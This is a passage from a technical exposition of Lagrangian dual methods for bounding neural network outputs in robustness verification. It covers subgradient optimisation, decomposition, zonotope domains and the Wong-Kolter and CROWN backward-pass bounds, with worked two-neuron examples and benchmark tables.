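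No m gives a bound below 3. For every m, D(m) is at least −6m and at least 4 + 2m, so it is at least any weighted average of the two. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the m terms cancel and the average is 3. The exact maximum is 2, so the duality gap is 1. The linear program also gives 3, as expected, since Salman and colleagues proved that the two bounds agree for the common activation functions.

Like the triangles, the dual cannot prove the limit of 2.5. It can prove a limit of 3.5, and the verifier doesn't need to find the minimum to do so, because any m from about −0.58 to −0.25 is enough.

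The example also shows why the dual has to keep the ranges of a and b. If a could be any number, ReLU(a) + m·a would grow without limit as a rises whenever m is above −1, and as a falls whenever m is below 0. Every m meets at least one of these conditions, so the bound would always be infinite. A derivation can do without the ranges if it starts from a linear program and restricts the multipliers. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) does this for a linear program with extra constraints. Its hidden variables are unbounded once the constraints move into the objective, so their coefficients must be zero, which gives equations that the multipliers must satisfy. Wong and Kolter removed such equations by substitution, which made their dual unconstrained but no longer convex. By keeping the ranges, Dvijotham and colleagues get a convex dual that accepts any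 multipliers.

### A convex problem in place of a non-convex one

To get the best dual bound, the verifier minimises D over all real values of the multipliers. There are at most two multipliers per neuron, so this problem is not much bigger than the exact one. Unlike the exact one, it is convex.

D is convex in the multipliers even though the ReLUs are still there. For any fixed values of the h_k and z_k, every bracket in the Lagrangian is just a number, so the Lagrangian is a linear function of the multipliers plus a constant. D is the maximum of these functions over all choices of values. Halfway between two sets of multipliers, each function equals the average of its values at the two ends, so it cannot exceed the average of D at the two ends. The same is therefore true of their maximum, D, as convexity requires. The ReLUs affect only which functions are included in the maximum. The textbook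 appendix *Lagrange Duality* gives the same result for minimisation problems, where the dual function is concave even when the original problem is not convex.

For a ReLU network with a box of inputs, finitely many linear functions are enough, because each variable only has to be checked at the ends of its range and perhaps at zero. D is therefore piecewise linear. In the example, it has three pieces: −6m for m below −1/2, 4 + 2m for m between −1/2 and 0, and 4 + 6m for m above 0. A sigmoid network needs infinitely many linear functions, so its dual function can have curved parts.

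Convexity also explains why it was safe to use a single m. Swapping m1 and m2 does not change the bound, so the point halfway between (m1, m2) and (m2, m1), where the multipliers are equal, gives a bound at least as good.

### Subgradients

The obvious way to minimise D is to follow its slope downhill. At a kink there is no single slope, so the method uses a subgradient instead. A vector g is a subgradient of D at the multipliers μ (writing μ now for all of them together) if, for every other choice μ′,

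```
D(μ′) ≥ D(μ) + g · (μ′ − μ)
```

The linear function on the right touches D at μ and is never above it. Where D is smooth, the only such g is the gradient. At the kink at m = −1/2, every number from −6 to 2 is a subgradient, including zero, because D has its minimum there.

Evaluating D also gives a subgradient with almost no extra computation, because the values of the brackets at the maximising point are a subgradient. If the multipliers change, that point is still available, and the Lagrangian there changes by exactly the brackets times the change in the multipliers. D is the maximum of the Lagrangian, so its new value cannot be lower than the Lagrangian's new value at that point.

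*Subgradient Methods* (Boyd and Mutapcic, 2008) interprets the resulting algorithm as a price adjustment. The multipliers are prices for resources, and each step raises the prices of overused resources and lowers the prices of underused ones. In the verification dual, where the verifier is minimising, each step subtracts the step size t times the error from the multiplier. For instance, when a is larger than x1 + x2, m1 goes down, which makes large values of a less attractive.

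A fixed step size can keep the method from reaching the minimum. Take t = 0.1 in the example and start at m = 0, a kink where any slope from 2 to 6 is a valid subgradient. With a slope of 4, the first step goes to m = −0.4, where the bound is 3.2. The slope there is 2, so the next step goes to −0.6, past the minimum, and the bound rises to 3.6. The slope is now −6, so the third step returns to 0. The method repeats these three points forever, and the bound never falls below 3.2.

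On a smooth function the gradient shrinks near the minimum, so even with a fixed step size the moves get shorter. Near a kink the gradient doesn't shrink. However close m is to −1/2, the slope is 2 on one side and −6 on the other, so the step sizes have to shrink according to a schedule, usually one chosen in advance. Boyd and Mutapcic prove that the best value found converges to the minimum if the step sizes tend to zero but their sum grows without limit, so that the steps can cover any distance to the minimum. With t = 0.1/√k at step k, the bounds in the example are 3.20, 3.25, 3.61, 3.41, 3.23 and 3.07. They go up as well as down, so the verifier has to store the lowest.

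The rate of convergence comes from following the distance to the minimum instead of the bound. One step of size t changes the squared distance to the best multipliers by at most

```
−2t·(D − D*) + t²·G²
```

where D* is the minimum and G is the greatest length a subgradient can have. Adding this up over k steps, and choosing the step size that is best for the resulting formula, guarantees an error of at most RG/√k, where R is the starting distance. In the example R = 1/2 and G = 6, so a guarantee of being within 0.01 of the minimum takes 90,000 steps, for a function of one variable that anyone could minimise with a pencil. Boyd and Mutapcic put it more generally: cutting the initial uncertainty by a factor of 1,000 takes at least a million steps if one relies on this guarantee.

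A cleverer use of subgradients does not help in the worst case. Tibshirani's *Subgradient Method* gives a theorem by Nesterov about methods that move only along combinations of the subgradients they have already computed. If the number of steps k is smaller than the number of variables, there is a convex function on which every such method remains at least RG/(2(1 + √(k + 1))) above the minimum. Subgradient methods in general need four times as many steps to halve their error, while gradient descent on smooth functions needs about twice as many.

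Methods that use the special structure of verification duals can do much better. With a single multiplier, they don't need to take steps. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) bounds a neuron's value under an additional linear constraint by going through the kinks of the dual function until the slope changes from negative to positive. In its worked example, the slope changes sign at a multiplier of 5, which gives an upper bound of −3. In the two-neuron network with m1 = m2, the same procedure would reach −1/2 directly.

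With more multipliers, a method can get stuck at a kink that is not the minimum. In the two-neuron network, the bound is 4 at m1 = m2 = 0. Changing either multiplier alone does not lower it, but moving both to −1/2 lowers it to 3. A method that adjusts one multiplier at a time, and moves only when the bound improves, would stop at 4. A subgradient step can also fail to lower the bound. All inputs give the same Lagrangian value at this point, and if the computation picks (1, 1), the errors in the two equations are 0 and 2, so the step changes only m2.

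Steepest descent can converge to a point that is not a minimum, even when it finds the best point along each downhill direction and never lands on a kink. The lecture slides *Subgradient methods* describe an example of this from Wolfe.

However, a verifier seldom has to find the minimum. It can stop once the bound falls to zero, which may take only a few steps if the property holds by some margin.

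### Tests in 2018 and a later comparison

Dvijotham and colleagues tested mostly on networks with smooth activation functions (sigmoid and tanh), because for ReLU networks their dual has the same optimum as the linear program already in use. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of test image and wrong label. They compared their bounds with the results of an attack and with an earlier semidefinite method, which works only for networks with one hidden layer.

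On these image classifiers, the dual bounds were nearly tight for pixel brightness changes of up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The semidefinite method gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. The dual method also worked on deeper, adversarially trained networks, including one for CIFAR-10. The researchers believed their bounds for CIFAR-10 were the first non-trivial ones, though they admitted that the model was rather poor. Wong and Kolter, among others, already had stronger guarantees for brightness changes of up to 26, but on networks trained to make those bounds tight.

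Two of the other tests verified very different properties. In one, a network predicted from a GitHub project's history whether the project would pass 40 commits within 250 days. An attacker could alter the input features by 3 percent at every time step, and the dual bounds, combined with dynamic programming, gave an upper limit on how often the prediction could flip. In the other, an attacker divided a fixed budget of changes between two handwritten digits to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. Here too, the upper bound came close to what an attack achieved.

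These results are for particular networks, and the dual gives no advance guarantee of how loose its bound will be. The same paper does give guarantees of this kind for a narrow case: one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and a round input region of radius ε. If ε is small enough, a simple iteration finds the exact worst input. For larger ε, a quadratic approximation is off by at most a constant times ε³. Both results use algorithms other than the dual, and the authors say that the assumptions rule out most practical situations.

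De Palma and colleagues worked on the dual again in 2021, this time on a ReLU network for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 12/255 per pixel. They took the initial multipliers from a single backward pass, which gives a much better starting point than zeros, and then used Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each step using recent gradients. They decreased the step size linearly from 0.01 to 0.0001, which worked better than constant steps or steps proportional to 1/t.

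Optimising the multipliers took about a thousand times as long as the backward pass and gave clearly tighter bounds. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the exact optimum of the linear program but was extremely slow. Stopping it early made its bounds much worse and saved hardly any time, since each iteration takes a long time. This is good evidence that a method that can stop at any point is useful in practice. However, given the same running time, a dual with the same optimum and fewer multipliers produced consistently better bounds than the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues.

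## Why the dual stops at the relaxation, and what changes when fewer constraints are moved

On the two-neuron network, the best dual bound and the triangle linear program both give 3. They agree because the best bound from any Lagrangian dual depends only on which constraints stay together in the inner maximisation. When each ReLU stays by itself, the bound cannot be tighter than the triangle program's. Keeping each ReLU together with the neuron's inputs lowers the bound on this network to 2, the exact answer.

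### The best dual bound is a maximum over a convex hull

Take any problem that maximises a linear function f(x) over points x that lie in a closed and bounded set X and also satisfy the linear equations Ax = b. The set X need not be convex. If the equations move into the objective with multipliers μ, the bound is

```
maximum over x in X of   f(x) + μ · (Ax − b)
```

For a fixed μ this expression is linear in x, apart from a constant, so its maximum over X is also its maximum over the convex hull of X. The verifier then looks for the μ that makes this maximum smallest. On a closed, bounded and convex set, a minimax theorem says that the order of the two steps doesn't matter, so suppose that x comes first and μ second. If Ax differs from b, some μ makes the expression as low as one likes, and that x is useless for the maximisation. If Ax = b, the multiplier term is zero and f(x) remains. Therefore

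```
best dual bound  =  maximum of f(x) over x in the convex hull of X with Ax = b
```

The moved equations hold exactly at the optimum, even though the verifier only penalised their violation. All of the loss comes from the remaining constraints, because the dual replaces the set they define with its convex hull. Geoffrion proved this for integer programs in 1974, and Lemaréchal gave a general treatment in 2001.

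The ReLU equations are not linear, so applying this to a network requires a small change. We introduce a variable y_k = ReLU(z_k), keep that equation as a constraint, and move the linear equation h_k = y_k instead. The Lagrangian is the same as before. The remaining constraints are the input region, the range of each entry of h_k, and the requirement that each pair (z, y) lies on the graph of its own ReLU between l and u. None of these constraints connects one neuron to another, so the convex hull of the set they define is the product of the hulls of its parts, and the hull of each ReLU graph is the triangle. Adding the moved equations back as ordinary constraints gives the triangle linear program.

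In the two-neuron network, at the best multipliers, m1 = m2 = −1/2, the values a = 2 and a = −2 tie for the maximum. Neither equals x1 + x2, which is 1 at the input (1, 0), but the hull also allows weighted averages of the two. If a is 2 with weight 3/4 and −2 with weight 1/4, its average is 1, which satisfies the equation, and the average output is 1.5. This is the false point at which the linear program reaches 3.

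The dual also replaces the input region with its convex hull. If an attacker may change at most k pixels, each by at most ε, the best dual bound covers even images in which more than k pixels change, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε and the absolute changes add up to at most kε.

### The theorems about verification duals

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, dualising the exact problem works no better than dualising the relaxed one, because their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program. Salman and colleagues extended this result to other activation functions with two theorems, both for a convex input region.

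In the relaxed problem, each activation lies between a convex lower function and a concave upper function. Their Theorem 4.1 states that this problem and its dual have the same optimum if both functions have a finite Lipschitz constant between the pre-activation bounds, meaning that their slopes are bounded. An upper function like the square root near zero would fail this condition. For ReLU networks with a box of inputs, the relaxed problem is a linear program, so linear programming duality is enough.

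By Theorem 4.2, the duals of the exact and relaxed problems have the same optimum if the relaxation uses the tightest possible lower and upper functions and each nonlinear layer is "non-interactive". A layer is non-interactive if no two of its outputs depend on the same input to that layer. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers are non-interactive, as is max-pooling when the pooled groups do not overlap. When the groups overlap, the convex-hull principle gives the hull of the whole layer, which can be smaller than the set obtained by relaxing each output separately, but can also be harder to optimise over.

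Together, the theorems imply that the duality gap of the exact problem equals the relaxation gap of the best layer-by-layer relaxation. Both gaps are 1 in the example. With duality, the bound takes less computation and is valid at every step, but the verifier is as incomplete as before.

### Giving each neuron its own copy of the inputs

The principle also suggests a remedy, which is to keep more constraints together. In the two-neuron network, let the first neuron use the inputs x1 and x2, and let the second use separate copies, x1′ and x2′. The only equations to move are x1 = x1′ and x2 = x2′. With multipliers p1 and p2, the Lagrangian is

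```
ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1′ − x2′) + p1·(x1 − x1′) + p2·(x2 − x2′)
```

It splits into one problem for each neuron. If both multipliers are zero, the first neuron reaches 2 at (1, 1), the second reaches 2 at (1, −1), and the bound is 4. The two copies disagree about the second input, so the multiplier that matters is p2. Setting (p1, p2) = (0, −1) makes high values of x2 less attractive to the first neuron and low values of x2′ less attractive to the second. Both subproblems now maximise a convex function over a square, so it is enough to check the corners:

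| Corner | ReLU(x1 + x2) − x2 | ReLU(x1′ − x2′) + x2′ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

Each maximum is 1, so the bound is 2 and the gap is gone. The multipliers don't have to be exact to prove the limit of 2.5. With p1 = 0, any p2 between −1.25 and −0.75 is enough.

The improvement comes from a smaller hull. The triangle involves only the variables a and y1, and it allows y1 = 1.5 at a = 1 because 1 is a weighted average of 2 and −2. The new hull also involves the inputs. The input (1, 0) lies on the edge of the square where x1 = 1, so it can only be a weighted average of points on that edge. On that edge, y1 = 1 + x2, which is linear, so every weighted average that equals (1, 0) gives y1 = 1.

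This does not always help. For three points joined by three edges, Soltanalian's Max-Cut network has six neurons and a maximum of 2. When all three inputs are 1/2, the hull of each neuron over its inputs still allows an output of 1/2, because this point is halfway between an input pair where the neuron outputs 1 and another where it outputs 0. The bound is therefore 3, the same as with triangles. To get a tighter bound, the verifier would have to keep several neurons in one subproblem.

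The subproblems get harder as fewer constraints are moved into the objective. A subproblem with one neuron involves all of that neuron's inputs, and every input shared between subproblems needs its own multipliers. For 100 neurons reading 784 pixels, that means 99 × 784 = 77,616 multipliers instead of 100. The maximisation is still manageable because the verifier can treat the neuron's on and off cases separately, but a subproblem with k neurons can have 2^k cases. If a whole layer and its inputs stay together, the subproblem is as hard as verifying a one-layer network, which is NP-hard.

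### Lagrangian decomposition

Copying variables so that a problem falls into blocks is called Lagrangian decomposition. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) applied it to whole layers. Each vector z_k appears in two places, as the result of a linear layer and as the input to a ReLU layer. They give each place its own copy, zA_k for the result and zB_k for the input, and move only the agreement between the copies. In the convention used here, the problem becomes:

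```
maximise     c · h_L + d + sum over k = 1, ..., L of  ρ_k · (zB_k − zA_k)
subject to   h_0 in the input region
             zA_k = W_k h_(k-1) + v_k                 for k = 1, ..., L
             (zB_k, h_k) in the neurons' triangles    for k = 1, ..., L
```

Each block consists of a ReLU layer and the linear layer after it. Within a block the neurons still separate. Let s be the total coefficient of a neuron's output h, which is an entry of −W_(k+1)ᵀ ρ_(k+1), or of c in the last layer. For an unstable neuron the verifier maximises ρz + sh over the triangle, and only the three corners matter:

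```
max( ρ·l,  0,  (ρ + s)·u )
```

There is one multiplier per neuron. In the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, every neuron before the last layer has two, μ and λ. The proof that the decomposed bound is at least as tight for the same μ comes down to a single inequality. With ρ = μ, the decomposition maximises μz + sh with h = ReLU(z). Adding and subtracting λh gives

```
max of [ (μz − λh) + (λ + s)h ]   ≤   max of (μz − λ·ReLU(z))  +  max of (λ + s)h
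```

Both terms on the left use the same value of h, while the two maximisations on the right, which is the older dual, can use different values. Suppose l = −2, u = 2, μ = −1/2 and s = 1. With λ = 0, the two terms on the right are 1 (at z = −2) and 2 (at h = 2), for a total of 3, while the decomposition gives max(1, 0, 1) = 1.

De Palma and colleagues added that the two bounds are equal when λ = −s, because the last term is then zero. The decomposition therefore automatically uses the best λ for any μ, and it searches a smaller space of multipliers that always contains an optimum.

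They also proved that the two duals have the same best bound, which is again that of the triangle linear program. Keeping whole layers together gains nothing here because the linear layer that stays with the ReLUs is the one after them, which only computes weighted sums of their outputs and does not restrict which pre-activation values can occur together. In the example, the gap closed because keeping the inputs also kept the linear layer before the ReLUs, which does restrict those combinations.

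### Two solvers and their running times

Bunel and colleagues gave two algorithms for the decomposed dual. The simpler one takes subgradient steps, which they call supergradient steps because the algorithm maximises a lower bound. Each step solves the blocks, computes zB_k − zA_k for every neuron, and subtracts a multiple of this difference from ρ_k.

The second algorithm, a proximal method, subtracts a penalty of ‖zB_k − zA_k‖²/(2η) from the objective for each layer, solves the resulting problem, and then subtracts (zB_k − zA_k)/η from the multipliers. The squared term prevents the problem from separating into blocks, so the method solves it only approximately, with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. That algorithm replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, maximises the approximation with the same three-corner comparison, and moves part of the way towards the result.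 The objective is quadratic along that line, so a formula gives the best distance to move. The user has to choose η instead of a schedule of step sizes. The final bound is the ordinary dual function evaluated at the last multipliers, so errors in the inner solution cannot make it invalid.

De Palma and colleagues compared these solvers inside a branch-and-bound verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs. They used 100 properties of medium difficulty for each network, with a one-hour limit per property. The table gives the average time, counting a timeout as an hour, and the share of properties that timed out.

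| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi on the linear program | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| All equations moved, subgradient | 813 s (20%) | 639 s (13%) | 257 s (4%) |
| Decomposition, subgradient | 776 s (19%) | 562 s (12%) | 229 s (3%) |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |

Gurobi was the slowest on all three networks, although its bounds are the tightest of the four. On these averages, the proximal solver processed about 40 to 80 times as many subproblems per second. Part of this difference is due to hardware, since Gurobi ran on six processor cores while the dual methods ran on a graphics processor that handled 200 or 300 subproblems at once. In the 2020 experiments, where Gurobi had a single core, the difference on the deep network was even larger (3,007 seconds against 385), though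 on a different set of properties.

Decomposition has a much smaller advantage over the older dual, saving almost no running time on the base network and about a fifth on the other two. Each of its steps also takes longer, so 160 subgradient steps on the new dual took about as long as 260 on the old one. In a separate test of the bounds alone, Bunel and colleagues optimised the old dual and then inserted its μ into the new one. This tightened the bound for most images, as the proof allows, but optimising the new dual from the start nearly always gave better bounds.

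### Zonotopes in place of boxes

In the decomposed dual, the verifier still lets zB_k range over a box. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) replace the box by a zonotope, a set of the form

```
{ c + E·t :  every entry of t lies between −1 and 1 }
```

where c is the centre and the columns of the matrix E are called generators. A zonotope is a box after a linear map, so it can record that neurons share inputs. In the two-neuron network, the pairs (a, b) form the zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), which is the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2. The maximum of ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) over the diamond is 2, so the bound is exact even with all multipliers at zero.

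In deeper layers the zonotope is only an approximation. The DeepZ procedure passes it through each ReLU layer by enclosing every unstable neuron's graph in a parallelogram, which is larger than the triangle. Jordan and colleagues show that the smallest box around the DeepZ zonotope is the box that Wong and Kolter's method gives. For the same multipliers, the zonotope therefore gives a bound at least as tight as that box.

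They also prove that maximising the inner objective over a zonotope is equivalent to verifying a network with two linear layers, and so is NP-hard. Their algorithm, ZonoDual, loosens the subproblem by dividing the neurons of a layer into small groups and treating the groups as independent. With groups of one neuron, the relaxation is the box again. With groups of two, the zonotope is a polygon and the objective is linear on each quadrant, so the maximum is at a corner of the polygon, at a point where its boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. A polygon with m generators has 2m corners, and the algorithm can list all these points in O(m log m) time.

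ZonoDual first optimises the multipliers with groups of two. It then merges groups, usually only in the last layer or two, and gives the larger subproblems to a mixed-integer solver. The solver may stop early because any upper bound on a subproblem is enough.

One long run on a small MNIST network began with 1,000 steps using pairs. Merging into medium-sized groups then improved the bound by 4.8 in 1.4 seconds. Another 50 steps on the multipliers, now with the mixed-integer solver, improved it by only 0.8 and took over two and a half minutes. Merging into still larger groups then improved it by 5.3 in eight seconds. On this network, at least, keeping more constraints together improved the bound far more, and in far less time, than continuing to adjust the multipliers.

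The next table gives the share of MNIST images that three methods proved robust.

| Network | Epsilon | Decomposition with boxes | ZonoDual | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 19.8% | 28.5% | 69.9% |
| 8 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 19.1% | 21.8% | 62.0% |
| 5 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 33.2% | 41.8% | 77.4% |
| 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 27.4% | 29.7% | 73.5% |
| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 16.6% | 52.6% | 72.7% |

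Zonotopes tripled the share of images verified on the convolutional network but added less than three percentage points on the networks with eight layers. This is probably because the parallelograms add slack at every layer, so the deeper zonotopes rule out fewer combinations of values. β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method that is now part of α,β-CROWN, verified far more images on every network. It was also faster on the convolutional network, taking 7 seconds per image against ZonoDual's 38. ZonoDual does not branch, and Jordan and colleagues suggest using it to compute bounds inside a method that does. They are unsure whether it could overtake β-CROWN even then, because β-CROWN computes each bound so quickly.

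The ZonoDual paper's abstract reports improvements over the linear program in both tightness and time, but whether ZonoDual is faster depends on the task. For a single final bound on a six-layer MNIST network, ZonoDual with pairs took 10.9 seconds and the linear program took 4.8. When the linear program was also used to compute the pre-activation bounds for every neuron, it took 2,132 seconds. Using box decomposition for those bounds and ZonoDual for the final one took 52 seconds.

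### Multipliers that are functions

A richer multiplier can also tighten the bound. At the false optimum of the two-neuron network, a is 2 with weight 3/4 and −2 with weight 1/4, while x1 + x2 is always 1. A multiplier that is a number gives a linear penalty, which depends only on the average, and both averages are 1. A penalty that includes a squared term can distinguish a from x1 + x2, because the average of a² is 4 while the average of (x1 + x2)² is 1.

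Let φ be any function. Subtract φ(a) from the first neuron's objective and add φ(x1 + x2) to the input's, and do the same for b and x1 − x2. For real network values the terms cancel, so the bound is valid. Take

```
φ(a) = a/2 + a²/5
```

Each neuron then contributes the maximum of |a|/2 − a²/5, which is 5/16, at a = ±5/4. The input contributes the maximum of x1 + (2/5)(x1² + x2²), which is 1.8. The total is 2.425, so this multiplier proves the limit of 2.5, which no linear multiplier can do. The best multiplier of this quadratic form gives 1 + √2, or about 2.414. With φ = ReLU, the neurons contribute nothing and the bound is 2, but only because the input's problem is now the original verification problem.

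Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, developed multipliers of this kind for networks with random behaviour. The moved constraints require the distribution of values in each layer to follow from the distribution in the layer before. Each possible value of a layer has its own constraint, so the multiplier is a function of that value. They prove that any choice of functions gives a valid upper bound, and that some choice makes it exact when the objective is an average over the network's outputs. The best function for a layer maps each value to the average objective that the rest of the network would produce from it.

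For an ordinary network without randomness, that function is simply the rest of the network, and evaluating the bound is NP-hard. Users therefore have to choose a simpler family of functions and accept a looser bound. Even a quadratic function can be hard to work with, since maximising a convex quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general. The example was easy only because the maximisation splits into separate problems for x1 and x2. Berrada and colleagues allow approximate solutions of the inner problems while the multipliers are still changing, but the last evaluation must be exact or use a guaranteed upper bound.

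The tests used two kinds of random network. A Bayesian network draws its weights from a distribution, and a Monte Carlo dropout network switches neurons off at random. Both average their predictions over many draws. On a Bayesian network for MNIST, certified robust accuracy rose from 60.2 to 74.6 percent. The tests compared against earlier methods for random networks, so they do not isolate the benefit of using functions instead of numbers. The theory also assumes that every layer's values stay within known bounds. Gaussian weights violate this assumption, so the bounds hold only with high probability.

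For a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10, the property to verify was that the network should be less confident on unfamiliar kinds of images, even after an attacker has altered them. This was measured by the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence score than a random unfamiliar one. Earlier methods could guarantee only 0 percent. Functional multipliers raised the guarantee to 29 percent, which is still below the 50 percent that random scores would achieve.

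## Computing a dual bound in one backward pass

The dual methods described so far start from some set of multipliers and improve them over many steps. Wong and Kolter get a useful bound without iterating. They take the dual of the triangle linear program, in which equations link the multipliers of neighbouring layers, and solve those equations one layer at a time from the output back to the input. This amounts to a modified backpropagation with one free number between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. Any choice of these numbers gives a valid bound, but with more than one hidden layer the bound is generally not convex in them.

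### Equations between the layers

Take one unstable neuron with input z and output y, and let g be the coefficient that the later layers give to y in the objective. Moving the three sides of the triangle into the objective, with non-negative multipliers p, q and r, gives

```
g·y + p·y + q·(y − z) + r·( u(z − l)/(u − l) − y )
```

Inside the triangle the added terms are zero or positive, so the expression is at least g·y. But y no longer has any limits, so its total coefficient must be zero:

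```
r − p − q = g
```

The rest of the expression depends only on z. Write ν for the coefficient of z:

```
ν = r·u/(u − l) − q
```

Since z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, ν in layer k determines g in layer k − 1 through g_(k-1) = W_kᵀ ν_k. Multipliers picked at random would almost certainly violate these equations.

Working backwards makes them easy to solve, because g is already known when the computation reaches a neuron. At the optimum of a linear program, any constraint that does not hold with equality has a multiplier of zero. The upper side of the triangle meets the two lower sides only at the ends of the neuron's range, so Wong and Kolter take either r or p + q to be zero. If g is positive, then r = g. If g is negative, then p + q = −g, and only the split between p and q remains to be chosen. Wong and Kolter describe this split by a number s between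 0 and 1, with q = −s·g, which makes ν = s·g.

Where a larger output would raise the objective, the computation replaces the ReLU with its chord, which is never below it. Where a larger output would lower the objective, it uses the line y = s·z, whose slope s can be chosen freely from 0 to 1 because the line is never above the ReLU for any s in that range.

### The recursion and its objective

For a box with centre x0 that extends ε in each direction, the whole computation is:

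```
g_L = c
for k = L, ..., 1, and for each neuron in layer k:
    ν = g                  if l ≥ 0
    ν = 0                  if u ≤ 0
    ν = g·u/(u − l)        if l < 0 < u and g ≥ 0
    ν = s·g                if l < 0 < u and g < 0
    then  g_(k-1) = W_kᵀ ν_k

bound =  d  +  sum over layers of ν_k · v_k
            +  sum over unstable neurons of max(0, −l·ν)
            +  g_0 · x0  +  ε·(sum of the absolute values in g_0)
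```

The last line is the maximum of the linear function g_0 · x over the box. The line above it sums the slack from the chords, and the rest of the bound comes from the biases v_k.

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by 1 at a neuron that is on and by 0 at one that is off. This pass differs only at unstable neurons, where it multiplies by a fraction that depends on the sign of g. Wong and Kolter point out that the recursion is itself a ReLU-like network running from output to input, and they call it the dual network.

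For the objective y1 + y2 in the two-neuron network, both neurons have g = 1. Neither g is negative, so there are no slopes to choose. Both neurons also have u/(u − l) = 1/2, so ν = 1/2 for each, and the coefficients on the inputs are (1, 0). The chords contribute 1 each and the box contributes 1, for a total of 3, as before.

The recursion needs l and u for every neuron. It can compute them layer by layer, using each hidden neuron's z and then −z as the objective. Each bound takes one backward pass, so a network with thousands of hidden neurons needs thousands of passes, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) give the total as O(m²n³) operations for m layers of n neurons.

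### Slope rules

The objective x1 − y1 − y2 does have slopes to choose. Its exact maximum in the two-neuron network is 0, for instance at the input (0, 0), which means that y1 + y2 is never less than x1. Replacing each output by its lower line gives

```
x1 − s1·(x1 + x2) − s2·(x1 − x2)  =  (1 − s1 − s2)·x1 + (s2 − s1)·x2
```

and the largest value of this over the inputs is

```
|1 − s1 − s2| + |s1 − s2|
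```

If each slope is 0 or 1, the bound is 1 in all four cases. If both slopes are 1/2, the bound is 0, which is exact. The two lower lines then add up to (a + b)/2 = x1 and cancel the first term of the objective.

Salman and colleagues showed that several separately published methods perform this computation with different slopes. Wong and Kolter's method and Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, both use the slope of the chord, s = u/(u − l). With this slope, the factor for an unstable neuron doesn't depend on the sign of g, so the backward pass is linear and gives the same input coefficients for the upper and lower bounds. The neuron's upper and lower lines are parallel, and the region between them is the parallelogram used in DeepZ.

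Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. Their method, CROWN, sets s = 1 if u ≥ |l| and s = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is s·l²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − s)·u²/2 to the right, so the total is linear in s and smallest at s = 0 or s = 1. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, also picks 0 or 1 heuristically.

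The table applies these rules to two objectives on the two-neuron network, both with an exact maximum of 0.

| Rule | Slopes | Bound on x1 − y1 − y2 | Bound on −y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both slopes 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best slopes for each objective | 1/2, then 0 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed rule is best for both objectives. CROWN's rule is the worst of the three fixed rules on the second objective because the area under a line doesn't indicate where the optimum will be. The triangle linear program gives 0 in both cases, so all of this slack comes from the algorithm.

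On trained networks, CROWN's rule usually does better than the chord slope. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest ε that each method could certify, averaged over up to 100 images with randomly chosen wrong labels. They used binary search because l and u change with ε. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average was 0.00823 with the chord slope (Fast-Lin) and 0.00997 with CROWN. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, the averages were 0.00134 and 0.00169. CROWN took about twice as long, but less than 17 seconds per image on one processor core.

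CROWN also works for curved activation functions, as long as the curve can be bounded by one line above and one below. For a tanh neuron whose input range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve over that range and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero, which the program finds by binary search. Certifying networks with such functions took about 20 percent longer than certifying ReLU networks.

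The bound from a single pass with a fixed rule can still be very loose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Beta-CROWN* that such a pass proved only 16.0 percent of 1,000 MNIST images robust on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, although an attack failed on 84.2 percent of them.

### How substitution destroys convexity

The dual of the triangle linear program is also a linear program, so it is convex in p, q, r and ν. The substitution q = −s·g replaces a variable with a product, because g depends on the slopes of later layers. With one hidden layer, the substitution preserves convexity because g comes directly from the property. The bound in the example is a sum of absolute values of linear functions, which is convex.

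With two hidden layers of unstable neurons, and negative coefficients throughout, the input coefficients are

```
g_0 = W_1ᵀ S_1 W_2ᵀ S_2 c
```

where S_1 and S_2 are diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of each layer. Every entry of g_0 is a sum of products of a slope from the first layer and a slope from the second.

A chain of two neurons is enough to show the consequences. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(h1 − 1/2), and maximise x/4 − h2. The exact maximum is 1/8, at x = 1/2. Both neurons are unstable, both have negative coefficients, and the bound is

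```
B(s1, s2) = |1/4 − s1·s2| + s2/2
```

| s1 | s2 | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two. If B were convex, its value there could be at most 3/16, the average of 1/4 and 1/8.

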